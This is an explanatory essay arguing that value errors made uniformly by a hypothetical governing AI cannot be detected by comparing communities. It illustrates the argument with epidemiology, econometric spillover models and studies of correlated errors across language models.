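# Errors shared by all communities, and why comparing communities cannot reveal them

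## What can comparing communities tell us about a governing AI?

A governing AI is a hypothetical AI system to which people have entrusted major decisions for many communities, such as how to spend public money, what schools teach, and which harms the law treats as serious. A community here is a town, region or country that can have its own policies and whose outcomes can be measured separately. People who study the long-run effects of AI are interested in governing AIs because one mistake in such a system's values could affect everyone it governs. Comparing communities that do well with those that do badly can reveal some mistakes but not others. Because no AI system governs a civilization today, the evidence about which mistakes it can reveal has to come mostly from analogies with fields such as epidemiology and economics.

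### The scenario and its terms

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how an arrangement of this kind could last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The essay argues that people could use AGI to build an institution that faithfully pursues a chosen set of values for millions of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. This claim is about feasibility, and the essay says little about whether anyone would want such an institution. One danger it names is an institution with "poorly chosen and insufficiently flexible values".

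The safeguards it describes protect against drift away from the original values, but none of them helps if those values were wrong. The institution could store its values in many places and use digital error correction to keep the copies exact. It could start up a fresh copy of the original system for difficult decisions. It could also put the same question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and take the majority answer, which would remove mistakes that differ from copy to copy but not a mistake that every copy makes.

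A value error is a mistake about what is worth pursuing, rather than about how to achieve it. Suppose a governing AI closes a hospital because it wrongly predicts that patients will reach the next one in time. This is a mistake about means, and when patients die, the system has reason, by its own standards, to reopen the hospital. If it instead predicts the deaths correctly and closes the hospital anyway because it gives too little weight to old people's lives, it has made a value error, and it will keep the hospital closed even after recording the deaths.

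The makers of a system could miss an error like this, and even one that looks small can do great harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that people have usually lived amid serious moral wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, which were often not obvious at the time even to the victims. They suggest thinking of the value of a future as the product of many factors. If nine factors are perfect at 1 and a tenth is 0.1, the average is 0.91 but the product is only 0.1. On this view, a single flaw can deprive a society of most of its potential value, even if all its members approve of the society. If the factors add up instead of multiplying, the same flaw removes only nine percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views are demanding about what a near-best future requires, but a reader who doubts this has less reason to worry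 about small value errors.

Whether comparing communities can reveal an error depends on whether the error is local or shared. A local error is present in some communities and absent or smaller in others, while a shared error is present in every community being compared. A single system that applies the same values everywhere will tend to produce shared value errors, though circumstances can make their effects local. For example, a system that undervalues minority languages does no harm by doing so where everyone speaks the same language.

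The contrast is the difference in outcome between two communities or groups of communities. The baseline is the outcome that would have occurred without the error, and the damage an error does is the gap between the baseline and what happened. Nobody can observe the baseline of a community that has the error, so in practice people use another community that they believe to be free of the error as a stand-in.

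### Experiments in living

The hope of learning from differences in how people live is much older than AI. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "there should be different experiments of living". He argued that a variety of opinions is useful because people are fallible and most of what they take for truth is half-truth. He thought the same held for ways of life, whose worth should be "proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them". Mill accepted custom as evidence about how to live, but he noted that the people who formed a custom may have had too narrow an experience or misread it, and that what was right for them may not suit someone in other circumstances. When a few people try something new and it works better, everyone else can adopt it.

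Mill was thinking of individuals who experiment on themselves at their own risk, but later writers applied the idea to whole communities. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, names the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Ryan Muldoon among those who extended it to politics, and connects it with the American judge Louis Brandeis's 1932 argument that the states of a federation can serve as laboratories. Manor also finds a tension in this tradition between freedom, which means letting people form, join and leave communities as they please, and learning which rules cause which outcomes. To learn that, someone has to plan the variation and put controls in place, because it is hard to tell what made the difference when communities differ in everything at once.

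William MacAskill made the most sweeping proposal of this type in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book about humanity's obligations to later generations. He suggests founding charter cities, which have their own laws and institutions, for almost every social model anyone can think of, including Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist communitarian ones. "We could find out, empirically, which of these brings about the best society," he writes, in a passage quoted in Matt Johnson's Quillette review, *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022). MacAskill's motive is fear of "value lock-in", in which a single value system persists for an extremely long time, and he thinks AGI makes this concern far more pressing.

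People could identify the best society by measuring how the cities fare or by seeing which ones residents choose to move to. MacAskill relies on the second method in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), where he says that individual free choice would let the best societies win out over time in his "morally exploratory world". He compares this world to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own visions and anyone may leave.

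Both ways depend on the cities differing in whatever matters, but cities with different institutions can still be run by a system with the same values. Suppose a single governing AI ran all of MacAskill's cities, each under its own constitution, and gave too little weight to loneliness. Researchers might rank the constitutions correctly even though every city was lonelier than it needed to be. A family that moved from the worst city to the best would escape a bad constitution but would still be affected by the AI's error.

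The proposal's real-world example is also harder to interpret than it looks. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) notes that the one political experiment the book mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's, in China. Johnson quotes MacAskill's figures: Deng created a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1979, and average yearly income there grew by a factor of two hundred over forty years. This compares the city with its own past, but the right baseline is what Shenzhen would have become without the zone, and the rest of China was changing too. Johnson notes that farm output doubled within four years of the end of collective farming in 1978, and he attributes China's growth to market reforms that had similar effects in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In its intervention report on charter cities, Rethink Priorities says it is very unsure how much of China's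 economic liberalization to credit to Shenzhen. It is similarly unsure about the value of what new charter cities could teach, which it says may be high.

Johnson has moral objections to using inhabited cities as laboratories, and he thinks that studying existing societies and the historical record already teaches us what such experiments would. He may be right for many questions, but his alternative also relies on comparing societies, and it can only draw on differences that happen to have arisen.

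### Ten towns

Comparing communities can work very well. Imagine a governing AI that runs ten towns of similar size and wealth. Every year the residents rate their lives from 0 to 100, and each town's average rating is the outcome measure, the index people use to judge how a community fares. The AI picks three towns by lot and, in each, replaces the neighborhood schools with one large school on the outskirts. It correctly judges that this saves money and raises exam results, but it gives too little weight to the hours children now spend on buses and the friendships parents used to make at the school gate.

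Two years later, the seven towns that kept their schools score 68, 69, 70, 70, 70, 71 and 72, an average of 70. The other three score 63, 64 and 65, an average of 64, which is six points lower.

There are 120 ways to choose three towns out of ten, so if the new schools had made no difference, the chance of randomly drawing the three towns with the lowest scores would have been 1 in 120. The residents therefore have good reason to blame the policy rather than bad luck, and they know they can return to the old schools because seven towns still have them.

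The seven towns could stand in for the baseline because the AI chose the three towns by lot, the seven did not have the harmful policy, nothing that happened in the three affected them, and the annual rating reflects the kind of harm the policy did. Real comparisons often lack one or more of these conditions. Even here, the six-point gap does not establish a value error, because a mistaken forecast of bus times could have produced the same gap. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out whether the AI had foreseen the long journeys and gone ahead anyway.

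The harmful policy affected only three towns, but the faulty weighting behind it belongs to a system that runs all ten. The residents found out only because the AI happened to limit the policy to those three. If it had merged the schools everywhere, all ten towns would have scored about 64, and nobody would have known that 70 was possible. Comparing towns cannot reveal a harm they share, because subtracting one town's score from another's removes it.

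### If everyone smoked

Epidemiologists face the same problem. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) imagines that everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. A case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who do not, could not then identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because both groups smoke. A cohort study, which follows a group over time and records who falls ill, would fail for the same reason. The sick would differ from the healthy in how well their bodies withstand smoke, so researchers would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease.

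Rose allowed that in one sense they would be right. Where everyone has the same exposure, individual susceptibility does determine who gets the disease, but it doesn't determine how much of the disease there is. He separated the causes of cases, which explain why one person fell ill and another did not, from the causes of incidence, the rate at which a population produces new cases. He illustrated this with real data on blood pressure in London civil servants and Kenyan nomads. Individuals varied about as much in each group, probably for much the same mainly genetic reasons. Yet high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. A researcher who studied only the London group could explain all the variation there and never learn that the whole population's pressure was raised.

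The same problem arises with communities in place of people and a value error in place of cigarettes. Suppose the AI has merged the schools in all ten towns, and towns with many clubs and choirs now score 66 while towns with few score 62. An analyst who compares the towns will find that weak civic life predicts low ratings, and will recommend more clubs. More clubs may help, but they do nothing about the school mergers. This is worse than finding nothing, because the analyst has a reasonable answer to a different question and no particular reason to keep looking.

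The core of Rose's argument requires only that everyone has the same exposure, so it is not limited to disease. In some ways, the AI case is harder to study. There are far fewer communities to compare than people in a large epidemiological study, and communities trade with and imitate one another. A value error could also be spread thinly over thousands of decisions, which would make it harder to identify than a single habit like smoking. But a governing AI would be easier to study in one respect, because a system that sets policy for many communities could deliberately vary it between them, whereas no researcher could order half a population to smoke.

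Researchers could find the link between smoking and lung cancer because, as Rose remarked, the populations they studied held roughly equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers. He also noted that all the water in Scotland is soft, and that within Scotland there was no visible relation between soft water and local death rates from heart disease. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies much more, there was a strong correlation. This does not prove that soft water causes heart disease, and Rose called the harm only possible. But the example shows that whether an error is shared depends on which communities are compared, and that an error shared by every community in one set can be local within a wider set.

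He also advised, more generally, looking for a population or period with a different exposure. Under a governing AI, there might not be one. How serious this is depends largely on how much of the system's error is shared, because ordinary comparison can reveal much of the rest. To detect the shared part, people would have to create the contrast themselves, either by giving communities different policies to learn from the differences, or by keeping some community outside the AI's influence as a baseline. Whether either would work is an open question. Either would also mean that some people live under a policy that turns out worse, or go without something their neighbors receive, so that others might learn from it.

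## Why does an error made everywhere leave no difference to see?

A short model makes precise why a shared error leaves no contrast, and it also helps to show when this conclusion fails. Write Yᵢ for the outcome of community i, such as its average life rating. Then

Yᵢ = T − B − Dᵢ + εᵢ

Here T is the best outcome the communities could reach. B is the loss from the shared error, which has no subscript because it is the same everywhere. Dᵢ is the loss from local error in community i. The last term, εᵢ, is noise, such as the effect of a rainy survey week, which raises some scores, lowers others and averages to zero over many communities. The model assumes that all the communities could reach the same T and that no community's policy affects another.

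### Subtracting one community from another

The contrast between communities i and j is

Yᵢ − Yⱼ = (Dⱼ − Dᵢ) + (εᵢ − εⱼ)

T and B appear in both outcomes, so both drop out. Apart from noise, the contrast depends only on the local errors.

Suppose that T is 80, B is 15, and ten towns have local losses between 0 and 4, with two towns at each whole number. Without noise, the best two towns score 65, the worst two score 61, and the average is 63. An analyst who compares them will find a 4-point gap and advise everyone to copy the best towns. If the advice works, all ten towns score 65, and the average town recovers 2 of the 17 points it was losing. Every town still loses the other 15, but the analyst has no differences left to explain and may well conclude that the job is done.

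Part of a local error can stay hidden in the same way. If every community's local loss were one point larger, all the scores would fall by one and the gaps between them would not change. So an error that varies between communities still has a shared part, equal to the loss in the least affected community. Comparing communities can reveal only the loss beyond that amount.

Researchers often remove common factors on purpose. To keep a worldwide recession from distorting a study of whether richer countries are more democratic, a researcher can compare countries within each year, which amounts to subtracting the year's average from every country's figures. Kropko and Kubinec (2020), in *Interpretation and identification of within-unit and cross-sectional variation in panel data models*, set out the algebra of this step and point out that it eliminates anything that changes over time but is the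 same in every country. It works even if nobody has measured the common factor or knows about it. This helps when the common factor is a recession, but the same step removes a shared value error just as thoroughly.

### Why more communities do not help

A skeptic might think that the governing AI makes no shared error and that 65 is the best these towns can do. In the model, this means that T is 65 and B is 0. In every town, the skeptic will predict the same score as someone who thinks that T is 80 and B is 15, or someone who thinks that T is 70 and B is 5. Any values for which T minus B is 65 fit the data equally well.

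Statisticians call a quantity identified if enough data would determine its value. B is not identified here, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose the noise in a town's score is typically about 3 points. The average over ten towns will typically be off by about 1 point, and the average over a thousand towns by about 0.1. With a thousand towns, the analyst knows very precisely that the average score is 63, but has learned nothing about how much higher it could have been. T cannot be more than 100 on the rating scale, so B cannot be more than 35. Two people who start with different opinions about where B lies between 0 and 35 have no reason to move closer together, however many towns they compare.

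Economists run into the same limit when they study shocks that hit everyone at once. Ablay, Xu and Wang (2026), in *When Does N Buy Precision?*, consider how to estimate the way a change in monetary policy affects different firms, using records of many firms over relatively few years. Adding firms can help a researcher measure how the response of a heavily indebted firm differs from that of other firms. But adding firms does not add policy changes, because each change happens once for all firms. When the researcher removes whatever is common to all firms in a period, the responses are known only up to an additive constant, so one could add the same number to every firm's response without contradicting the data.

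These economists have an easier task in one respect than people under a governing AI would. Monetary policy changes from year to year, so the economists can also compare one year with another, whereas a value error that a governing AI had from the start might never change.

### The missing intercept

So far, we have assumed that no community's policy affects any other. If policies do have such effects, called spillovers, comparing communities can not only miss a harm but make the harmful policy look good.

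Macroeconomists know this as the missing intercept problem. If they plot each region's outcome against its policy and draw a line through the points, the slope tells them how outcomes differ between regions with more and less of the policy. The intercept is the height of the line, and an effect that reaches every region moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, explain the problem using government spending:

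yᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + γXₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the output of region i in year t, xᵢₜ is government spending in that region, and Xₜ is average spending across all regions. β is the effect of a region's own spending when the average stays fixed, and γ is the effect of the average on every region. Within any one year, α + γXₜ is the same for all regions, so it is part of the intercept, and comparing regions gives only β. But if spending rises by one unit in every region, the average also rises by one unit, and each region's output changes by β + γ.

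The sign of γ depends on how the regions are connected. It can be positive if people in a region that receives more money spend some of it on goods from other regions, or negative if a boom in one region draws workers away from the others.

Suppose a governing AI can grant tax breaks to employers who move to a town. Each unit of tax break raises the town's rating by 0.8 by attracting employers and lowers it by 0.3 by leaving less money for public services, so β is 0.5. All the employers come from other towns in the group, so each unit added to the average tax break lowers every town's rating by 0.8, and γ is −0.8. The total effect, β + γ, is −0.3. The table shows how the ratings of ten towns change, compared with having no tax breaks, as more of the towns receive a tax break of ten units.

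| Towns with the tax break | Change in those towns | Change in the other towns | Contrast | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | +4.2 | −0.8 | 5 | −0.3 |
| 5 of 10 | +1.0 | −4.0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 10 of 10 | −3.0 | no such towns | none | −3.0 |

As long as some towns have the tax break and others don't, those with it are 5 points ahead. Each town also gains 4.2 points by adopting it, whatever the others have done. Yet each adoption lowers the average across all ten towns, and when they all have the tax break, each is 3 points worse off than when none had it. By then there is no town without the tax break left to compare them with. As with the school mergers, the scores alone cannot show whether the AI made a value error or a bad forecast.

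*From Cross-section to Aggregates* includes a starker case, in which spending does nothing for the regions that receive it and harms those that do not, so the regions with high spending still do better than the others. The same problem affects a well-known estimate by the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who attributed a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period they studied to competition from Chinese imports. They got this figure by scaling up a result from comparisons between regions, which is valid only under strong assumptions, according to the slides. This doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, since γ could be small or could make the true effect larger.

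In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labor markets in France. They randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each market to assign to the program (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose the individuals. Eight months later, assisted job seekers were more likely than the others to have found stable work, a statistically significant difference. However, the gains did not last, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who were left out. Overall, the program had very little net benefit.

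A researcher who compared only assisted and unassisted people within the same city would have concluded that the program worked. Crépon and colleagues could detect the displacement because some cities had many assisted job seekers and others had few or none. If the program had covered everyone in France, they could not have compared cities either.

Communities can affect one another even without trade or migration. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) describes a simplified model of an economy whose regions do not trade and share only a central bank. When one region's government spends one more unit than the others, its output is one unit higher than theirs. But the extra spending also raises inflation, and the central bank responds by raising the interest rate for everyone, which reduces consumption in every region. One more unit of spending therefore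 adds less than one unit of output to the economy as a whole. Comparing regions reveals the one-unit difference in output but not the fall in consumption, because all regions face the same interest rate.

A governing AI could connect communities in a similar way. If it paid for everything out of one budget, a generous policy in one town would leave less money for the others, even if the towns had no other contact. To recover β + γ, analysts would need something beyond the comparison, such as evidence from changes over time or a model of how the communities affect each other.

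### When the harm spreads

Spillovers can also turn a local error into a partly shared one. Suppose five of ten towns adopt a policy that would make each of them lose 4 points if the towns were isolated. Because the harm spreads, those five lose only 3 points each, and the other five lose 1 point each. The total loss is still 20 points, but the difference between the two groups has fallen from 4 points to 2.

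Antibiotic resistance is an example, because resistant bacteria can travel from places that use many antibiotics to places that use few. *The role of "spillover" in antibiotic resistance* (2020) describes mathematical models in which the effect of a population's antibiotic use on its own resistance could shrink by as much as half if just 1 percent of interactions are between populations. Data from American states and European countries are consistent with the models, as pairs with more contact tended to have more similar levels of resistance. However, the figure of one half is a prediction from the models, and the data are observational.

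Another study looked for this kind of spread and did not find it. Earlier trials in Africa had found that giving young children the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year reduced child deaths by 14 to 18 percent but increased resistance in the treated villages. If resistance had also spread to the untreated villages, the two groups would have looked more alike and the trials would have underestimated the harm. Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues checked for this in Niger, where a trial had randomly assigned 594 villages to azithromycin or a placebo (*Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin*, 2025). They measured resistance genes in 30 other villages, 15 of which received the placebo. After two years, resistance in those 15 villages was still at its starting level, however much azithromycin the surrounding villages had received.

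With only 15 placebo villages, the result does not rule out some spread. Srivathsan and colleagues also estimated the effect of 5,000 additional doses within ten kilometers, with a 95 percent confidence interval that ran from a large fall in resistance genes to a 90 percent increase. Still, their finding suggests that spillovers should not be assumed, and that anyone who suspects one should look for it in the place and period in question.

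### Blaming the vulnerable

We can be misled in a different way when everyone has the same exposure but some people are more vulnerable to it, as in Rose's imaginary population of smokers. *Epidemiology in a Changing World* (Pearce, 2010) discusses a real example, phenylketonuria. A child develops this disease only if they have a particular gene and eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet and few people have the gene, so nearly all the variation in who gets the disease is genetic. Yet doctors prevent it by changing the diet in the first years of life.

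Pearce then imagines a planet where everyone has the gene and diets vary. The same disease would look purely nutritional there. On both planets, removing either the gene or the diet would prevent every case. Each is therefore responsible for 100 percent of the cases, and it makes no sense to divide responsibility between them so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

A shared value error could have the same effect as the diet. In the ten towns with merged schools, the average rating would have been 70 without the mergers, which lowered it by 4 points in towns with many clubs and by 8 in towns with few. The analyst who recommends more clubs may help the lower-scoring towns, but those towns had no disadvantage before the mergers. If she tells them to become more like their neighbors, she holds them responsible for a harm that the AI did to everyone.

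This mistake becomes easier to make as an exposure becomes more common. Pearce illustrates this with a hypothetical population of 10,000 people in two periods. Half the population smokes in the first period and 90 percent in the second. In both, 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers develop lung cancer, so smoking multiplies the risk by ten. The first two rows of the table give Pearce's figures, and the last two apply the same risks to one population where nearly everyone smokes and another where everyone does.

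| Share who smoke | Lung cancer cases | Share of cases due to smoking | Share of variation explained by smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100 | 82% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 1,820 | 89% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 1,982 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 90% | 0% |

The third column gives the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had smoked. In the first period, there would have been 200 cases instead of 1,100. The last column gives how much of the variation in who gets cancer can be predicted from whether people smoke. As smoking spreads, it causes more cancer and accounts for a larger share of cases, but it explains less of the variation.

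If officials ranked problems by how much of the variation in ratings each one explains, they would lose interest in a harmful policy as a governing AI extended it to more communities. Other causes of low ratings, such as weak civic life, would seem increasingly important even if they had not changed.

Pearce also corrects Rose's distinction between the causes of cases and the causes of incidence, because where everyone smokes, smoking causes individual cases as well as the overall incidence. Pearce thinks it matters more to distinguish what causes the disease from what causes the variation in it. Similarly, if a governing AI makes the same error in every town, that error can be the main reason a particular town is doing badly, even though it doesn't explain why that town is doing worse than the next one.

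The last two rows of the table differ in whether a comparison is possible. When 99 percent of people smoke, a researcher can still compare them with the 100 who do not, of whom about 2 will develop lung cancer. The estimate will be rough, but it will improve with a larger population. When everyone smokes, there is nobody to compare them with, however large the population. Pearce agrees that researchers can study a nearly universal cause as long as some variation remains. In his view, the greater difficulty is that people rarely think to investigate something that has become a normal part of life.

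### Unequal doses and local conditions

So people can learn about an error that affects every community if it affects some more than others. Suppose the AI has merged schools in every town, and the new journey to school takes 20 minutes in some towns, 40 in others and 60 in the rest. The towns are otherwise alike, and their average ratings are 75, 70 and 65 respectively. Comparing them shows that each additional 20 minutes lowers the rating by 5 points. If the first 20 minutes had the same effect, the rating without any journey would be 80, a baseline that people can work out even though no town still has it.

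The weak point is the extrapolation from a 20-minute journey to none, because no town has kept its old school. Perhaps losing the neighborhood school does most of the damage, and the length of the journey matters less. If the first 20 minutes lowered the average by 15 points, the baseline would be 90, and the three observed averages would be unchanged. De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025) say in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption* that when every unit receives some dose of a policy, there is no true control group. Units with a dose very close to zero can take its place. Without such units, researchers can calculate a range for the effect or assume a particular form for how it varies.

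Comparing communities that received different doses doesn't recover the missing intercept either. If long school journeys in one town also harm people in other towns, comparing towns by journey time will still leave out that harm.

How much people can learn depends on how much exposure to the error varies between communities. With 100 towns, noise of about 3 points in each score, and journey times that typically differ from the average by 20 minutes, an analyst could estimate the effect of an extra 20 minutes to within about 0.3 points. If journey times typically differed by only 2 minutes, the same estimate would be off by about 3 points, and matching the earlier precision would take 10,000 towns. Adding communities helps here, unlike when an error is perfectly shared, but a governing AI that treated its communities very consistently might not have enough of them.

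Local conditions can produce differences even when the dose is the same everywhere. Suppose the AI gives too little weight to old people's lives and closes the small hospitals in every town. The closures lower a town's rating by 2 points if 10% of its residents are over 70, and by 6 points if 30% are. Comparing the towns will show that those with more old people have lower ratings. An analyst who suspects the closures can treat this as a clue and ask whether these towns already had lower ratings before the hospitals closed. An analyst who doesn't suspect them may conclude that old people are harder to please, which is the same mistake as in the phenylketonuria example.

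Even an analyst who draws the right conclusion will find only the part of the harm that varies with age. If the closures also make every town lose 3 points because residents of all ages worry about accidents, the gap between older and younger towns will still be 4 points, so comparing them will not reveal the 3-point loss.

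## How much of the error of today's AI systems is shared?

Communities under a governing AI could lose more without anyone noticing if they shared more of its error. Nobody can yet measure how much they would share, but researchers have measured two related things in language models: how often a model's mistake about one country recurs in its answers about other countries, and how often different models make the same mistake.

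### Why copies of one system err alike

A governing AI would probably run as many copies, with at least one for each town. All the copies would have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. If the training data contained little about the lives of old people in the countryside, every copy would have the same gap. Developers also train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and every copy has any habit of reasoning the model picks up this way. The operators would also give the copies written instructions, and a badly worded sentence in instructions shared by all the copies would affect every town.

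Copies in different towns would not behave identically, because their records and perhaps their local instructions would differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest comparing whole configurations, including a system's memory and tools, rather than models alone.

However, varying the instructions may not change much. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed work by students in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and put each question to a model 50 times. The questions included GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions that students gave to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for every student who tried the question, the model gave a single wrong answer at least 80 percent of the time. On average, only two or three students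 tried each question, and they may have shared code, so their prompts may not have differed much.

### Imitating survey respondents in 12 countries

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) is the study that comes closest to comparing communities. Researchers sometimes survey language models instead of people because it is cheaper. Zerhoudi took 60 questions that people in 12 countries had already answered for the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center. Six language models from four families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) then answered each question repeatedly, posing as randomly chosen residents of each country.

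For each answer option, Zerhoudi compared the average share of simulated respondents who chose it with the share of real people who did. Zerhoudi calls the share in one country a level, and the contrast is again the difference between two countries' levels. If the models overestimate support for a statement by 20 points in both France and Japan, both levels are wrong but the contrast is still correct.

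Zerhoudi divided each model's error on an answer option into three parts:

error = a + p + m

Here a is common to all six models and the same in every country, p is common to the models but varies between countries, and m is specific to one model. The table shows how much each part contributed to the variance of the errors, a measure of their spread that gives large errors extra weight.

| Part of the error | Share of error variance | Does it remain when countries are compared? | Does it make the models disagree? |
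|---|---|---|---|
| a: same for all models and countries | about 37% | No | No |
| p: same for all models, varies by country | 21% | Yes | No |
| m: specific to one model | 42% | Where it differs between countries | Yes |

The models therefore shared 58 percent of the error variance (95 percent confidence interval: 53 to 65). Of that shared part, 65 percent (56 to 72) was constant across countries, so it cancels when countries are compared, just as B does in the model of the ten towns.

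If a single model governed all 12 countries, more than 37 percent of the error could cancel when the countries are compared. Suppose one model overestimates support for a policy by the same amount in every country and the other five models do not. The table classifies this error as specific to that model, but it would still cancel in a comparison of countries governed by that model.

Zerhoudi tested whether researchers could use disagreement among the models to spot bad estimates before they had any human answers. An estimate counted as bad if it was clearly more than ten percentage points off, and as good if it was clearly within ten points. Zerhoudi set aside estimates that sampling error made too uncertain to classify. The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate comes with more disagreement than a randomly chosen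 good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Disagreement among the six models predicted error with an AUC of 0.71 for levels and 0.87 for contrasts, which are differences between two countries. An error common to all six models moves their answers by the same amount, so they can agree closely on a level that is badly wrong. Taking a contrast removes the largest part of this common error. A larger share of the remaining error is specific to individual models, which makes them disagree.

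This helps a researcher who only wants to know how countries differ, but it is a problem for anyone trying to find a shared error, because disagreement among the models reveals that error no more than a comparison of countries does.

The contrasts were still not very accurate. Their average error was 16.6 percentage points, against 19.9 for levels, and only a fifth of them were clearly within the ten-point margin. The explanation for the gap in AUC is also less certain than the gap itself. When Zerhoudi kept only the answer option that the models chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and to 0.35, worse than chance, for levels. Zerhoudi accepts that this check limits what one can conclude about the mechanism.

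A further test supports the explanation. Zerhoudi used human answers from seven countries to calculate the models' average error on each answer option. Subtracting these errors from the models' estimates for the other five countries cut the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. When Zerhoudi instead subtracted the errors calculated for unrelated questions, as a placebo, the average error typically rose to 24.6 points. The correction helped most on questions where the error had varied least across the seven countries. It did not change how much the models disagreed, because it shifted all their answers by the same amount.

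People can estimate a shared error where they have no data, as long as they have reliable answers from elsewhere and the error is similar in both places. In this study the reliable answers came from surveys of real people, and comparing the simulated answers with each other could not have replaced those surveys.

### A unanimous jury

In principle, people could guard against a governing AI's mistakes by asking several AI systems and trusting the answers on which they agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this method on 500 competition mathematics problems, using four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work. All four gave the same answer on 85 percent of the problems, and 99.5 percent of those shared answers were correct.

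On the 198 questions of GPQA's hardest set, all four models gave the same wrong answer six times, or 3 percent of the time. Liu inspected the six cases and found that two were grading mistakes. In one of them, the models had answered "1, 2, and 4" and the answer key said "1, 2, 4". That leaves four real failures, a corrected rate of 2 percent:

- Asked for an enthalpy of formation, a measure of the energy involved in making a compound, all four models gave 1900 kilojoules per mole. The key gave the same quantity per gram, as 11.44 kilojoules.
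- All four linked an absorption line in the light from a distant object to the well-known 21-centimeter line of hydrogen and answered accordingly, but the key named the cold atomic gas between the stars.
- For a particle accelerator called a synchrocyclotron, all four set up the calculation in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- All four identified the right product of a chemical reaction but left out the same details about its three-dimensional structure.

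Liu attributes these failures to conventions and rules of thumb that all the models had learned. The enthalpy example is mild, since the models got the chemistry right and differed from the answer key only in the unit. In the accelerator example, they agreed on a wrong number.

The 2 percent rate is a share of all the questions, including the many on which the models disagreed. Liu reports that unanimous answers on GPQA were correct 76.9 percent of the time, which implies there were only about 26. After the two corrections, about 15 percent of the unanimous answers were still wrong. The problem may not be confined to science. In the case study, Liu counts no unanimous errors in 530 mathematics problems, but in the main results he reports a rate of 4 percent on a set of olympiad problems. Liu did not check those errors by hand, so some could be grading mistakes too.

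Liu also measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. If each of four models is wrong on a share q of the questions and the correlation between their errors is ρ, Liu's formula for the chance that all four are wrong is

q × (qk + 1)/(k + 1) × (qk + 2)/(k + 2) × (qk + 3)/(k + 3), where k = 1/ρ − 1

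The table applies this formula to four models that are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. Except for the zero, the correlations are Liu's averages over five tests.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Questions on which all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary independent models | 0 | 0.2% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 6.4% |
| Models from one family | 0.52 | 7.5% |
| One model asked four times | 0.68 | 11.2% |

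The four wrong answers may differ, so unanimous errors are rarer than this. Still, the table shows that asking many copies of one system and taking the majority answer, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, offers less protection than you would expect from the number of copies. Models from different families offer more protection, but their errors are still far from independent.

### Would systems from different companies help?

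If different companies' systems governed different communities and made unrelated mistakes, each mistake would be local, and comparing the communities could reveal it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. It examined 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and another 349 models on about 12,000. Among the 71 models, when two both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among the 349, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

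Models from the same company made more similar errors, but this explained only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Replacing several governing AIs with more accurate ones might therefore lead to fewer mistakes but make the remaining ones more similar.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how to interpret such figures. Two students can both fail the hardest questions on an exam without having influenced each other or learned from the same bad textbook. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation in the smaller group disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

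However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, they all fail the question, and their shared error makes the question look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of similar statistical models that predicted people's incomes. Analyzed alone, the models seemed to err independently, and the correlation between their errors became visible only when the analysis included other kinds of models. The same thing happened with OpenAI's language models.

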